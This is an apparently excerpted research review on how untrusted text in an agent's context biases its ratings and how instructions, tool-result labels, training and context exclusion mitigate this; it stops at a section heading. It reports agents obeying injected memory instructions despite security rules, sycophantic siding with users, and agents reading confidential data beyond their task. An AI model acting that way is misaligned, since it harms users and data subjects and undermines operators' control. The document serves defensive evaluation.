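Psychologists call it anchoring when an irrelevant number pulls a person's estimate towards it. Language models show a similar effect. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) asked models for quantities such as the weight of a pelican. Some questions first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, and others mentioned an unrelated number, such as the result of a slot machine. Depending on the model, 22 to 61 per cent of questions met the study's criteria for anchoring.

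Huang and colleagues then traced ten of these questions through Llama 3.1 8B by restoring parts of its internal state one at a time and checking how the answer changed. The words that introduced the anchor mattered only before the middle layers. They conclude that anchoring is a shallow effect that later reasoning might dilute, and tried several ways of reducing it.

| Method | Questions anchored, Llama 3.1 8B | Questions anchored, Qwen2.5 7B |
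|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Ask the model to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Supply background knowledge | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Ask the model to improve its answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Fine-tune it on unanchored conversations | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Contrast the predictions of earlier and final layers (two versions) | 37.5% and 38.5% | 40.0% and 38.0% |
| Have it set its own standards before answering | 24.7% | 40.8% |

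No method eliminated anchoring. Each model was tested on at most 100 questions, so most of the differences come down to a few questions. The last method clearly helped Llama, but with Qwen it reduced one kind of anchoring and increased the other. The request to think carefully did not mention the anchor, so its failure is little evidence about whether an explicit instruction to ignore the number would work.

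The layers in which the effect arises differ between models. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, gave four models 100 questions with nine possible answers each, preceded by a sentence about a slot machine that included a number. In the matched control, a string of Xs of the same token length replaced the number. They estimated how much each connection between a model's components strengthened the anchor's answer relative to the correct one. The important connections began mainly in the earlier layers in two Llama models, as Huang and colleagues had found, but in the middle and later layers in two Qwen models.

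Within each model, low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their most important connections. The connections that Owusu and colleagues identified with low anchors also accounted for nearly all of the effect of high anchors, and vice versa. The results carried over less well between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. With low anchors, the top 5 per cent of connections in the base Qwen model accounted for 92 per cent of the effect, while an equally large set chosen by analysing the instruction-tuned version accounted for 29 per cent. A developer who found a way to block anchoring in one model would therefore have to test it again after further training. These results concern numbers and multiple-choice answers, so they don't show where in a model a campaign page has its effect.

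### What remains after an instruction to leave something out

Researchers have also examined the internals of models that follow an instruction to withhold something. In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024), Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models to reply "forgot" when a question concerned a word that the prompt had placed between special markers. If the marked word was "Paris", the model was supposed to reply "forgot" when asked where to find the Eiffel Tower.

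They then applied the model's final output step to each intermediate layer, a technique known as the logit lens, to see which word each layer ranked highest. Near the end of the prompt, "Paris" was already the leading candidate, and "forgot" overtook it only in the last layer. Takashiro and colleagues conclude that the models kept the answer internally and suppressed it at the end of the computation.

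That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. In the main example, "Paris" led at one token and "forgot" won at the next, so the two did not compete at the same position. In the versions where only the last layer was fine-tuned, the answer did not lead in any layer in seven of eight tests. The answer came from the model's training, since "Paris" also led when the prompt marked "Japan" instead. The experiment therefore shows that a model can reply "forgot" while still computing the answer, but it doesn't test whether a rejected document still affects a judgement.

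In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) later studied prohibitions that need no special training. They told Llama 3.1 8B to avoid a concept, for instance to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives, and analysed only the answers that avoided it. A simple classifier could still find traces of the concept in the model's internal state. At the last token, these traces were strongest in the first few layers and faded in later ones, whereas they stayed strong when the prompt mentioned the concept without forbidding it. The model therefore seems to have reduced the concept's presence as it computed the answer.

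The change in attention to the forbidden concept resembled the third row of the toy example. On average, attention was slightly lower than when the prompt simply mentioned the concept, but some heads in the middle layers gave the concept more weight. Ramnauth and Scassellati also report that the answers remained measurably closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than answers to prompts that never mentioned it. However, an instruction not to mention knives differs from an instruction not to be influenced by a page, and the knife instruction itself introduces the concept it forbids.

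In *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025), Mann, Saxena and colleagues report that telling a model "do not mention X" can make it more likely to produce X. They tested nine open models with 5,000 prompts, and the effect was minimal or reversed in one, GPT-OSS-20B. About 27 per cent of the attention heads made the forbidden word more likely and 30 per cent made it less likely, with the strongest of both kinds in the middle layers. But the prohibition may not have caused the increase, because contextual entrainment alone would predict an effect from a recent mention of X. They compared these prompts with neutral ones that contained no prohibition, and with ones where up to 1,024 tokens of other text followed the prohibition. Neither comparison separates the effect of forbidding X from the effect of recently mentioning it. A control prompt that mentions X without forbidding it would help to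 separate the two.

### Three explanations for the remaining influence

A page that the agent has promised to disregard could still affect its rating in at least three ways. The first is copying and association, where the page makes its own words and related ideas more likely, whether or not its argument is good. The effects of random words and slot-machine numbers fit this explanation best.

The model may also treat the mention of something as evidence that it matters, as models may have done with the reports in the caution tasks. If so, the official's request to read a page would increase the page's effect on the answer, even if its contents were weak.

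Finally, the model may respond to the instruction, or to signs that the page is unreliable, by reducing the page's influence, but by the wrong amount. The reduction may be too small, or so large that it pushes the rating past the baseline. Copying alone can hardly explain an overcorrection like that of Claude Opus 4.6 in Paeng's earbud experiment.

These explanations make different predictions, which an experimenter could test with variations on the campaign page.

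| Change to the experiment | Copying and association | Mention as evidence | Incomplete discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scramble the page so that its words remain but its argument is lost | Much of the drift remains | Drift falls, unless the model takes the topic itself as a hint | Little drift remains, because there is hardly any argument left to discount |
| Tell the model that a random draw selected the page | Drift stays about the same | Drift falls | Drift stays about the same, unless the model takes the draw as a reason to discount the page |
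| Vary how strong the reasons are for distrusting the page | Drift stays about the same | Drift falls as the page becomes weaker evidence | Drift falls with stronger reasons and may reverse |
| Switch off heads that promote words from the context | Drift falls | Drift stays about the same | Drift stays about the same |
| Switch off components that respond to the instruction to disregard the page | Drift stays about the same | Drift stays about the same | Drift grows |

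An experimenter would need to run several of these tests on the same questions and the same model, because no single test would distinguish the three processes. Scrambling a page, for example, also makes it look unreliable, and a head that promotes words from the context may have other functions. The three processes could also operate together, with some heads repeating the page's words while others reduce its weight.

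The passive-exposure studies described earlier do not identify the mechanism, because they measured what models chose or wrote without intervening on the underlying computations. Repetition of the options' names alone can't explain why reports of failure and success moved choices in opposite directions, since neither report mentioned the options. Hostile reviews made a wrong product more popular, which fits association better than persuasion, but reviews of the right product had no such effect. When Zheng and colleagues added a reminder to be critical, the model's choices changed even without a report, so a smaller gap between choices made with and without the report need not mean that the model gave the report less weight.

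## Telling the model to disregard content: what the tests show

An operator who leaves the campaign page in the traffic agent's context can ask the model to examine it critically, stay objective, ignore it, or answer as though it had never seen it. The operator can also label the page as outside material and let the model draw its own conclusions. These requests should be judged differently. A model asked to examine the page critically may still change its rating in response to a sound argument, but a model asked to ignore the page should give the rating it would have given without it.

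In the published tests, most of the instructions to disregard the added text reduced its influence only partly, if at all. Some moved the model's answers further from the baseline than giving no instruction did.

### Examine this critically

In September 2026, Zheng and colleagues reported a test of the instruction "When using external information, evaluate it critically." They added it to their caution tasks, in which a model reads a report of failures or successes elsewhere and then chooses between a more and a less cautious action. The five open-weight models from the main experiment received the instruction either in the system or developer message, or at the start of the task message. The models also answered every question with the instruction but without a report, which provided the necessary matched baseline.

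The table shows how often the models chose the less cautious action, averaged over the five models and both positions of the sentence.

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 42.7% | 34.2% | −8.5 pp |
| After a report of failures | 28.6% | 25.4% | −3.2 pp |
| After a report of successes | 64.2% | 57.1% | −7.1 pp |

The failure reports lowered the rate by 14.1 percentage points without the sentence and by 8.9 points with it, so the sentence cut their effect by about 37 per cent. It did not reduce the effect of the success reports, which raised the rate by 21.5 points without the sentence and by 22.9 points with it. The reduction for the failure reports is uncertain, because although its 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 9.8 points, the p-value after correction for multiple tests is 0.067.

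The reduction in the reports' effect is hard to interpret because, as the top row of the table shows, the sentence made the models more cautious even when they had nothing to evaluate. It lowered the baseline rate by 8.46 points and the rate after failure reports by only 3.23 points. The gap between the two conditions therefore narrowed by 5.23 points, mainly because the baseline fell.

Zheng and colleagues warn of "baseline-induced pseudo-robustness", in which an evaluator sees a smaller exposure effect and concludes that the model is using information better, when a shift in the baseline has contributed to the change. At the extreme, an instruction that made a model choose the cautious option in every run would reduce the effect of both kinds of report to zero without the model evaluating anything.

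Qwen3-30B-A3B showed this pattern almost exactly. Without a report, adding the sentence lowered its rate of less cautious choices from 48.2 to 35.4 per cent. After failure reports, adding it barely changed the rate, from 16.9 to 16.4 per cent. The measured effect of the reports therefore shrank from 31.4 to 19.1 points, although with or without the sentence, the model made almost the same choices after reading them.

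Choosing where to put the sentence involved a similar trade-off. Placing it next to the task reduced the effect of the failure reports by 7.3 points but lowered the baseline by 12.3. Placing it in the system or developer message reduced the effect by 3.2 points and lowered the baseline by 4.6. An operator who compared only the reductions in the reports' effect would prefer the first position and miss how much more it changed the model's ordinary decisions.

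The extra caution may have been an improvement, but the experiment can't show whether it was, because these tasks have no correct answer. For tasks that do have one, Zheng and colleagues recommend judging a safeguard by whether it makes decisions more accurate both with and without the added text.

### Be objective

The other reminder, "Please remain objective when answering this question," came at the end of the task message in the tests with Reddit comments. These tests used the same five models and the same topics of housing, energy and work.

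The reminder narrowed the gap between the choices that followed opposing comments by only about 15 to 20 per cent. The gap fell from 55.5 to 46.5 percentage points for housing, from 39.9 to 32.1 for energy, and from 27.8 to 23.7 for work.

This measure compares two exposed conditions, so the rate without a comment cancels out. Zheng and colleagues therefore take the smaller gap as a real fall in sensitivity to the opinions. That is probably right, but a reminder that pushed a model towards renting, regardless of which opinion it had read, would also narrow the gap. An evaluator could check for this by seeing whether the average of the two exposed probabilities had moved.

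The reminder worked fairly well on average, but its effect also varied widely between models. On housing, the gap fell from 55.4 to 38.8 points in Gemma 4 E4B but barely changed in Llama 3.3 70B, going from 66.4 to 66.8.

### Treat this as outside material

Developers train models to give tool results less authority than the user's messages, so labeling content as a tool result might have the same effect as telling the model to disregard it. Zheng and colleagues tested this by presenting the same reports either in a user message or as the response to a tool call they had written in advance. The table gives the shift in the direction of the report, in percentage points. A negative number means the model moved the other way.

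| Model | Failures, user message | Failures, tool result | Successes, user message | Successes, tool result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 18.5 | 22.0 | 18.5 | 15.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 24.4 | −13.9 | 28.5 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0 | 14.7 | 29.7 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.8 | 9.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.0 | 8.0 | 19.3 | 8.4 |

Moving the text had a larger effect than either reminder. The average shift after success reports fell by half, from 21.1 to 10.4 points, and Llama's shift after failure reports fell by more than three quarters. But Gemma's response to the failure reports did not weaken, and Mistral's reversed. The failure reports made Mistral less cautious, and the 95% interval for that shift excludes zero. An evaluator who checked only for movement towards the report would have counted Mistral as protected.

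The tool label may not have caused the reductions. The tool version also dropped the user's request to read the document and changed the position of the text and the structure of the conversation. The test used only one prompt format, and format made a considerable difference in the main experiment.

None of the tests described here used an explicit instruction such as "treat the following text as data only". The shopping task came closest, with a prompt that described the listed specifications as authoritative. Reviews of the wrong product still made the models more likely to choose that product.

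### Ignore this, or answer as if you did not know it

To test whether a model can ignore information when asked, an experimenter can compare its answer with the one it gives when the information is removed. Christian and Mazor (2026) applied this standard to race and gender in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They adapted 65 scenarios from an existing dataset, each involving a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or promotion, and varied only the person's race and gender. A blind version of each scenario left both out and used "they".

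The tests used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, and GPT-4.1, a commercial model from 2025. Each answer's score is the log-odds of "yes" against "no". The table gives the average distance between this score and the score of the model's answer to the blind version, ignoring direction.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Do not discriminate based on race or gender" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
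| "Please IGNORE all gender and race information" | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what the decision would have been without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted copy of the scenario | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction increased the distance. The request to imagine not knowing, which describes the desired result most exactly, did worst on both models.

Christian and Mazor also tested whether answers differed systematically between groups. The same instructions reduced some of those differences, but both models still favoured Black people under each of the first three instructions in the table, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly when the prompt told it to ignore gender or to imagine not knowing it.

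The two measures can disagree because one compares groups with each other and the other compares each answer with the blind one. Suppose a model gives a man's application log-odds of 1 and a woman's 2, while the blind version gets 1.5. If an instruction raises both to 5, the difference between them disappears, but each answer is now 3.5 away from the blind answer instead of 0.5. Something like this seems to have happened when the models were told to imagine not knowing. They became much more likely to say yes, especially in scenarios where their blind answer was no.

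In individual scenarios, an instruction could also reverse a bias. GPT-4.1 normally favoured men for a scholarship by 0.67 on the log-odds scale, but when instructed to give the decision it would have made without the applicant's gender, it favoured women by 1.95.

The last row of the table comes from a longer exchange in which the user showed the model the full scenario and asked for a version without race or gender. The researchers supplied a correct redaction as the model's reply, and the user then asked the model to imagine that it had never seen the original. With the original still in the context, the answers no longer differed significantly between groups, but they were still far from the blind answers.

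Part of the distance from the blind answers may come from the instructions themselves. The blind answers appear to have been collected without any instruction, so the comparison counts any general effect of adding one as a failure to disregard. For every instruction except the one against discrimination, the researchers also changed the opening words they supplied for Qwen's answer. Adding the same instructions to the blind scenarios, as Zheng and colleagues did with their reminders, would separate the general effect from a failure to disregard. Either way, an operator who wants the blind decision still doesn't get it.

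The log-odds scale also makes some harmless changes look large. When the probability of "yes" rises from 99 to 99.99 per cent, the log-odds rise by 4.6, but the decision stays the same. The distances therefore show that the instructions failed to reproduce the blind answer, but not how many decisions would have changed.

Christian and Mazor ran a similar test on sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. They gave the models 60 disputes, each with accounts from both parties, and swapped which account belonged to the user. Without an instruction, attributing an account to the user raised the log-odds of the model siding with it by 16.1 for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.3 for GPT-4.1.

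GPT-4.1's preference for the user fell substantially, to between 2.5 and 6.6, when the user wrote "Ignore the fact that one of these parties happens to be me" or "Answer as if you didn't know which party was me". But when the user wrote "Do not be sycophantic or biased in my favor", GPT-4.1 preferred the other party by 5.9. Qwen's preference for the user stayed above 11 with every wording.

The reversal may have occurred because "Do not be biased in my favor" gives the model a direction to move away from, while "ignore" gives none. If so, warning the traffic agent about a page hostile to the congestion charge could raise the charge's rating above its baseline. One result on one model isn't enough to establish this, but Claude Opus 4.6 overcorrected in a comparable way in Paeng's earbud experiment.

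### Saying that something makes no difference

An operator can also tell the model that a feature is irrelevant, without asking it to ignore anything. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, using prompts that describe a user for a model to simulate. One prompt describes a user who likes financial risk, another a user who avoids it, and both ask whether the user would choose a vivid tangerine phone case or an otherwise identical one in muted pewter. If the prompt doesn't mention colour preferences, the user's described attitude to risk often changes the model's choice.

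A statement was then added that the user has no consistent preference for colour saturation. Across 477 test cases and five open-weight models, changing the attitude to risk, or another trait that should not have mattered, still shifted the choice by more than 15 percentage points in 37.7 to 76.3 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When the statement gave a preference instead, such as for muted finishes, the share fell to between 0 and 3.6 per cent.

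The models had noticed the statement of neutrality. In a separate set of 800 evaluations, they reported it with at least 90 per cent accuracy but still shifted their choices in 515. That a model can restate an instruction correctly is therefore poor evidence that its judgement follows the instruction, just as detecting an injection was poor evidence of resisting it.

Ren and colleagues traced the difference to the definite preference, which worked mainly by adding a strong signal of its own inside the models. When they transplanted that sentence's value vectors into the neutral prompt, the unwanted shifts fell by 87 to 99 per cent. Transplanting only the attention weights had weak and inconsistent effects. The neutral sentence adds hardly any signal for either colour, so it does little to counter the effect of the risk description.

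Limits on the scope of the persona, prohibitions on drawing inferences from it, and detailed backstories also failed to remove the shifts consistently. The most successful instruction combined a limit on scope with an ordinary option to use by default. In ten-turn conversations, it reduced the drift in all eight commercial models tested. In three of them, the drift stayed very small at every measured turn, and the model still acted on the attitude to risk where that was relevant. But this instruction works partly by telling the model which answer to prefer.

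A forced choice between two equally good phone cases is a demanding test because a slight influence can decide it, but the problem also appeared in a more consequential task. Ren and colleagues had the simulated users choose between a volatile fund and a stable one, and stated that the brochure colours were random. The difference between risk-seeking and cautious users was 95.0 percentage points when the volatile fund had the vivid brochure, and 69.5 when the stable fund had it. Large gaps remained when the prompt told the models to ignore the colour. The effect was concentrated in three of the five models, and was close to zero or slightly negative in the other two.

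For the traffic agent, the equivalent of a definite preference would be an instruction to rate the charge at 60 whatever it reads. That would remove the drift but make the research pointless. The official needs the agent to stay open to evidence but resist the influence of one page, and no wording in the tests reliably achieves both.

### Why a ban on an action is easier

Instructions that forbid an action have worked better than reminders about judgement, none of which came close to eliminating an effect. In the customer-support test by Basta and colleagues, five of seven models never changed an account without valid verification, in 960 attempts each.

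Bans can also fail completely. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested agents whose long-term memory contained an unwanted instruction. Security rules in the system prompt gave no protection in seven of nine open-weight models. The other two models don't provide clear evidence that the rules worked, because one did not take the unwanted action even without the rules, and the other took it without them in one test but not in a repeat. Unlike the customer-support agent, Leong's agents had a stored instruction that resembled a company policy, which may have made its conflict with the rules harder to resolve.

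Even so, there are good reasons to expect a ban to be easier to follow. It specifies a tool call that the model must not make. Text in the context may make that call more likely, but this influence has no consequence unless the model makes the call. A rating can reflect much smaller influences, because even a slight one may be enough to change 61 to 60.

An instruction to disregard a page also leaves the correct output unspecified. The agent should give the rating it would have given without the page, but it has never worked out that rating. To comply exactly, it would have to simulate how it would respond in a different context, which the models in the race and gender test did badly.

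Compliance with a ban is also simpler to check, because one forbidden call in the log proves that the ban has failed, without any baseline runs. If 960 independent attempts contain no forbidden call, the true rate is probably below about 0.3 per cent. By contrast, showing that average drift is below 0.1 points would take about 550 questions, each run repeatedly in two conditions, according to the earlier calculation. An operator can also enforce a ban by blocking the call in the harness, so that the result no longer depends on whether the model obeys.

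A clean log is weak evidence that a ban works if the agent had no reason to take the forbidden action. In Leong's tests, three commercial models never took the unwanted action in 40 runs each, but took it in at least a quarter of runs when the user's request called for that kind of action. Tests of a ban therefore need to include tasks in which the forbidden action would be a natural step.

These advantages do not apply to the traffic agent's rating. An operator can forbid the agent to cite the campaign page and confirm from the report that it complied, but the rating could still have drifted.

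### Training a model to discount

A developer who can change the model's weights can use training instead of an instruction. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, trained four small models from 2023 and 2024 to discount unsuitable material such as fake news, hate speech, private data and false statements. Their method, Rescorla-Wagner steering, is named after a model of how animals learn to associate stimuli. They adapted that model to describe how strongly each part of a context influences an answer.

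During training, a model received a question with a mix of suitable and unsuitable passages. It learned to state which passages were unsuitable and then answer from the rest, in a single output. Extra examples contained only a few unsuitable passages, because the untrained models were especially sensitive to small amounts of unsuitable content.

GPT-4o scored each answer on how well it agreed with a reference answer and how well it avoided unsuitable content. The quality score was the average of the two, out of 100. The results for Qwen2 were as follows.

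| Share of unsuitable passages | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.1 | 77.6 |
| 5% | 61.9 | 76.4 |
| 95% | 47.8 | 76.2 |

In the untrained model, one unsuitable passage in twenty lowered the score by 12.2 points, nearly half the loss caused by nineteen. The trained model lost only 1.2 points with one such passage, and at most 3.5 points across all the proportions tested. Each loss is measured from the model's own score with no unsuitable passages. This avoids the baseline problem, because training raised that score as well as making the results less dependent on the mixture.

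Training the models to recognise unsuitable passages as a separate skill added little to ordinary fine-tuning on good answers. The benefit seems to depend on practising the judgement and the answer together. Ordinary fine-tuning did about as well as the new method when the proportion of unsuitable material was the same as in training, but became unreliable when the proportion changed.

The size of the improvement depends on who does the scoring. Wang and colleagues had people check 100 samples and report good agreement with GPT-4o. For Gemma 2, however, GPT-4o's score for absence of unsuitable content rose about 30 points with training, from 55.3 to 85.5, while the human score rose only 10, from 70.0 to 80.0. The human and GPT-4o scores agreed much better on how closely the answers matched the reference.

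These results are more encouraging than those for the reminders, but the two lines of research measured different things. A quality score can show whether false or hateful material appears in an answer, but it would probably miss a small shift in a rating that contains nothing from the page. Hate speech and fabricated news are also easier to label as unsuitable than a one-sided argument about transport, which may contain accurate figures. None of these studies trained a model to disregard one-sided arguments and then measured its stance against a matched baseline.

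### What an operator can claim

Suppose the operator of the traffic agent adds the instruction "evaluate external sources critically" and reruns the comparison that opens the report. The figures in this example are invented.

| Average rating of the charge | Without the page | With the page | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 61 | 54 | −7 |
| With the instruction | 57 | 54 | −3 |

With the instruction, the official would still receive a rating of 54, and requests that never involved the page would get a lower rating than before. The operator could truthfully say that the drift fell from 7 points to 3, but anyone who saw only the drift column would think the instruction had largely solved the problem.

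Any claim about an instruction's effect should therefore include all four averages. The drift within the second row shows how much the page still affects the model's judgement once the instruction is in place. The change from 61 to 57 is the effect of the instruction itself, which may or may not be desirable. If the operator wanted to recover the original judgement, the relevant comparison is between 54 and 61, and the instruction has achieved nothing.

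The test also needs a page slanted the opposite way, because critical prompting reduced the effect of failure reports but not of success reports. It should also include a page with a sound, relevant cost estimate. If the instruction stops the agent from responding to that page, it has suppressed useful evidence too.

Such a test needs many questions, because the reduction in drift is a difference between two differences. In the earlier example, drift averaged 0.3 points on a 7-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.8 between questions. An auditor would need about 1,000 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that an instruction cut this drift by a third, if the drifts with and without the instruction varied independently. The two drifts will often be similar for the same question, which would lower the number. But Zheng and colleagues had only 24 tasks, so it is not surprising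 that their 37 per cent reduction remained uncertain.

If the remaining drift passes an equivalence test, the operator can say that the drift lay within the chosen limits for the tested model, wording, position and texts. If it doesn't pass, the operator can report the measured reduction and the range of drift that may remain. Neither result shows that the agent disregards untrusted pages. The operator should repeat the test after changing the model or moving the instruction, because both changes altered the outcome in these experiments.

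## Keeping content out: what exclusion guarantees and what it costs

If the campaign page can't affect anything the model receives when rating the congestion charge, the page can't affect the rating either. An operator can establish this by checking how the system builds its prompts, for any model and any page, without measuring drift. The hard part is making sure that nothing else in the prompt depends on the page.

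### The guarantee

Let x be the official's request, c the text that the operator wants to exclude, and z the complete context from which the model produces its judgement y. Earlier steps, such as searches, may involve chance, so the same x and c can lead to different contexts. The probability of a given judgement is an average over those contexts:

P(y | x, c) = Σ_z P(y | z) · P(z | x, c)

The term P(y | z) leaves out c because the model computes its output from z alone. Now suppose that swapping c for any other text c′, or for no text at all, leaves the probability of every context unchanged. Then P(z | x, c) = P(z | x, c′), every term in the sum stays the same, and

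P(y | x, c) = P(y | x, c′)

The drift is therefore exactly zero on every question, not just on average. Individual ratings will still vary from run to run, and on some services so will the probabilities, but the excluded text doesn't cause this variation. Christian and Mazor found that GPT-4.1's log-probabilities varied substantially between identical calls, so they averaged 50 calls.

Exclusion that occasionally fails still limits the damage. If the page changes the final context in at most 2 per cent of runs, it can change the rate of any choice by at most 2 percentage points and the average rating on a 0-to-100 scale by at most 2 points.

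If the earlier steps can be replayed exactly, the operator can run the task with the page, with a mirrored page and with no page, then compare the final prompts character by character. Any difference means the exclusion failed. A match shows only that the exclusion worked for the pages tested, so the operator also has to trace which steps receive the page and where their outputs go. This is still far less work than an equivalence test.

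### How excluded text can still get through

An excluded page can still reach the model indirectly. The most obvious route is derived text, such as a summary that a model wrote after reading the page. A less obvious route is stored computation. Servers often keep the keys and values they computed for an earlier prompt and reuse them when a new prompt begins with the same text. This is safe if the page was never in the shared text. But if a harness cuts the page out of the middle of a prompt and keeps the stored keys and values for the text after it, these still include information from the page. To remove that information, the server has to recompute the keys and values for all the text after the page.

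The page can also change which other sources the agent finds. The agent may look up a study the page cites, or search for a rebuttal to the page's claims. The final context then includes a document that would otherwise have been missing, even though the context doesn't quote the page. An operator can prevent this by setting the searches before the agent opens any source, or by using a separate model call that never receives the page to choose them.

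Finally, a message can reveal what the harness removed. If the model reads "One page attacking the congestion charge has been withheld", it can infer that the charge has critics. A gap in the source numbering is a weaker hint of the same kind. A general notice that the selection may be incomplete does no harm if it appears in every run. Discarding or repeating runs in which a hostile page turned up would also break the guarantee, because the remaining runs would no longer be typical.

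How the harness should exclude a page also depends on which baseline the operator wants to match. If a search returns five pages and the harness always drops the one from the campaign group, the model receives the same four pages whatever that page says. But if the campaign page had never existed, the search might have returned another page in its place. To match that baseline, the harness would have to replace the dropped page with the next result.

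### What the guarantee doesn't cover

Exclusion guarantees only that a particular text is absent from a particular context. If the campaign group's arguments were in the model's training data, they may still have affected its rating of the charge. A newspaper article that repeats the group's claims can also bring them into the context. Keeping out a claim is much harder than keeping out a document, because the operator has to recognise the claim wherever it appears.

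A drift of zero also does not mean the rating is correct. An operator who removes every page against the charge and keeps every page for it can truthfully say the removed pages had no influence. The remaining pages could still produce a one-sided rating, as slanted selections of posts did in Usman's experiments.

Balancing praise against criticism may not fix this. In the shopping task of Zheng and colleagues, reviews made the wrong product more popular whether they praised or criticised it. So even if a filter removed equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable reviews, the rest could still steer the choice when most of them were about the same product.

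### Never fetching the text

The strongest method is to make the text unreachable. The harness can restrict the agent to an approved list of sources, or block any request for the campaign group's site. An approved list is safer than a list of banned sites, because the same page may exist at an address that nobody thought to ban. The harness also has to filter search results, because they often show an extract from a page before the agent opens it.

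Telling the agent not to fetch something is a much weaker safeguard. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents collect personal data that their task doesn't require, using 1,182 cases with invented records. In one, the agent needs two laboratory values for a patient and can request either those two fields or the whole record, which includes the patient's identity number and home address. Every case could be completed without the unnecessary data, and none contained an attack.

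All ten agents collected some unnecessary data, from 6.8 per cent of cases for Llama 3.2 3B to 52.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents that completed more tasks also tended to collect more of it. Five of the agents then received a system prompt that listed the protected categories and told them never to expose sensitive data without explicit authorisation.

| Agent | Without the directive | With the directive | Share of the original rate that remained |
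|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.6% | 6.9% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 10.0% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.4% | 16.8% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.6% | 11.8% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.2% | 36.5% | 76% |

The directive forbade exposing the data but not reading it, so a more exact instruction might work better. But even an explicit label can fail. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 opened a confidential assessment it didn't need, even though the file's name and listed properties both marked it as confidential. Telling an agent not to read something therefore doesn't exclude it, because the agent can still bring the text into its context.

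The benchmark also shows why an auditor should check the tool log as well as the answer. In about two thirds of the cases where Claude Sonnet 4 collected unnecessary data, the data was in its context but its main answer revealed no protected information.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that the people responsible for a workflow, not the agent itself, decide what the agent may read. They suggest enforcing this with approved sources, restricted fields and checks before each tool call, but they did not test these controls.

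### Removing it by source or field

Sometimes the harness has to fetch a source before it can separate the usable part from the rest. It can then delete material before any model reads it, using a fixed rule based on, for example, the publisher's name or the name of a database field. If the rule doesn't depend on the content of the deleted material, the guarantee applies to that material in full. In the laboratory example, a harness that passed on only the two requested values would keep out the home address whatever the agent asked for.

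This method fails when the remaining fields carry the same information. An application with the gender field removed may still contain the word "she" or the name of a women's football team. Free text is the riskiest field to let through, because it can contain anything. A rule that excludes content by publisher can also miss a campaign group's article if a newspaper reprints it.

Having a model do the redaction weakens the method further. Christian and Mazor instructed models to rewrite prompts to hide a person's gender. GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 33 per cent of its rewrites under one instruction and 18 per cent under another, while Qwen2.5-7B left them in 78 and 65 per cent.

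### Judging in a fresh context

If an agent has already read the text, the harness can start a new context for the judgement. This gives the full guarantee of exclusion only if nothing in the new context depends on the text. If the exposed agent writes the new prompt, that prompt depends on the text and may carry over its slant.

Christian and Mazor tested a version of this method in which the exposed model can consult a blinded copy of itself. They gave each model a tool that sends a prompt to a new instance of the same model and returns its answer. In principle, a model deciding on a loan can ask the copy for a decision without mentioning the applicant's race or gender, then adopt the copy's decision.

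The models often didn't use the tool. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen2.5-7B called it in 30 per cent of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24 per cent. When told not to discriminate, Qwen2.5-7B called it in 1 per cent of cases and GPT-4.1 never did. Some calls also left out the question, as though the copy could read the earlier conversation.

The researchers therefore supplied correct redactions themselves and tested what the exposed models did with the copy's answer. For a yes-or-no decision, they calculated the final probability of "yes" as

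P(yes) = b · P(yes | copy answers yes) + (1 − b) · P(yes | copy answers no)

where b is the copy's own probability of answering yes. If the exposed model always adopts the copy's answer, the right-hand side reduces to b, and race and gender have no effect. Any remaining effect comes from the cases in which the exposed model overrides the copy.

On race and gender, both models usually adopted the copy's answer. Their decisions no longer differed significantly between groups and were closer to the blind decisions than with no intervention, whereas instructions alone had moved them further away. In the earlier test, placing a correct redaction beside the original scenario had not brought decisions closer to the blind ones, so the improvement seems to come from the separate context.

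The results for disputes between the user and another person were less clear-cut. The copy received both accounts labelled with random letters, which hid which one was the user's. Qwen adopted the copy's verdict in 85 per cent of cases and GPT-4.1 in 79 per cent. GPT-4.1 adopted it 83 per cent of the time when it favoured the user and 76 per cent when it didn't. For Qwen, the figures were 94 and 89 per cent, which can't be reconciled with its overall rate of 85 per cent. Both models still favoured the user significantly, though much less than with instructions alone.

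The leftover bias may be small in practice. If the copy sided with the user half the time, GPT-4.1's rates imply that GPT-4.1 would do so in about 53.5 per cent of cases. Christian and Mazor interpret the overrides as knowing favouritism, because the model had seen an unbiased answer. But the exposed model may have weighed the copy's verdict as one piece of evidence alongside its own view of the dispute.

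The guarantee covers only the copy's answer, so an operator who wants a blind decision should have the harness use that answer directly, without returning it to the exposed model for approval. Christian and Mazor also suggest, but do not test, redacting the conversation itself so that the same agent can continue without the information.

### A separate reader that returns fixed fields

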